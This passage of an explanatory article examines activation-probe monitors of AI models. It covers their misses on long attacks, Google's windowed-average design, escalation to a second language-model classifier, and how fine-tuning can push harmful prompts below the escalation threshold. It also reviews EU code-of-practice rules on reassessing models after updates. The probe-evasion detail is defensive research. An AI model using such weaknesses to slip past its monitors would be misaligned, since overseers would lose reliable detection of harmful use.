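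The researchers fixed most of this by changing how the probe combines its scores. Their preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though it was trained without any long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% missed, but took 22 times as much compute. A test set of short prompts would not reveal this weakness to the company in the example, so the company should also recheck its probe when users start sending different kinds of requests, even if the model stays the same.

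Google's paper also recommends sending uncertain cases to a second classifier, a language model that reads the prompt. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than using either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. This should help after an update, because the second classifier doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations. But it receives only prompts whose probe scores fall between two limits. If fine-tuning lowers all the scores, some harmful prompts will drop below the lower limit and never reach the second classifier, so the company would have to reset both limits too.

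### What the rules require

The main official rules on repeating evaluations are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting expected the part on severe risks to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

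Those providers agree to complete a full risk assessment before they release a model. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case that the risks are acceptable has been materially undermined. One example in the chapter is further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model, though it needn't repeat parts that are still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says the process applies to new models and significant updates.

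Providers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case. If the case depends on a probe, the provider could list any fine-tuning without revalidating the probe afterward as one such condition.

The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and "model organisms" (models with planted behaviours). The list doesn't include probes, features or circuits, but it is not meant to be complete. In another passage, providers are asked to describe the limits of their safety measures. The example given is training that makes future bad behaviour harder to identify, which is close to the problem of training against a probe.

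The code also requires each provider to write a safety framework that says when it will run lighter evaluations between the full ones. The triggers can include time elapsed, the amount of training or a new stage of development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template for such frameworks with a section on "Reassessment for material changes". Some developers go further than the code's examples. Anthropic, for instance, reports internal checks in its system cards.

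Rules like these depend on deciding which changes are material. A report by the EU's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour as part of deciding whether the result counts as a new model under the AI Act. This measure is a reasonable basis for repeating behavioural tests, but it could miss a probe that no longer works, because fine-tuning can shift a model's activations without changing its answers much. A developer that relies on probes therefore needs to recheck them after any change to the weights, even one too small to count as material under the code.
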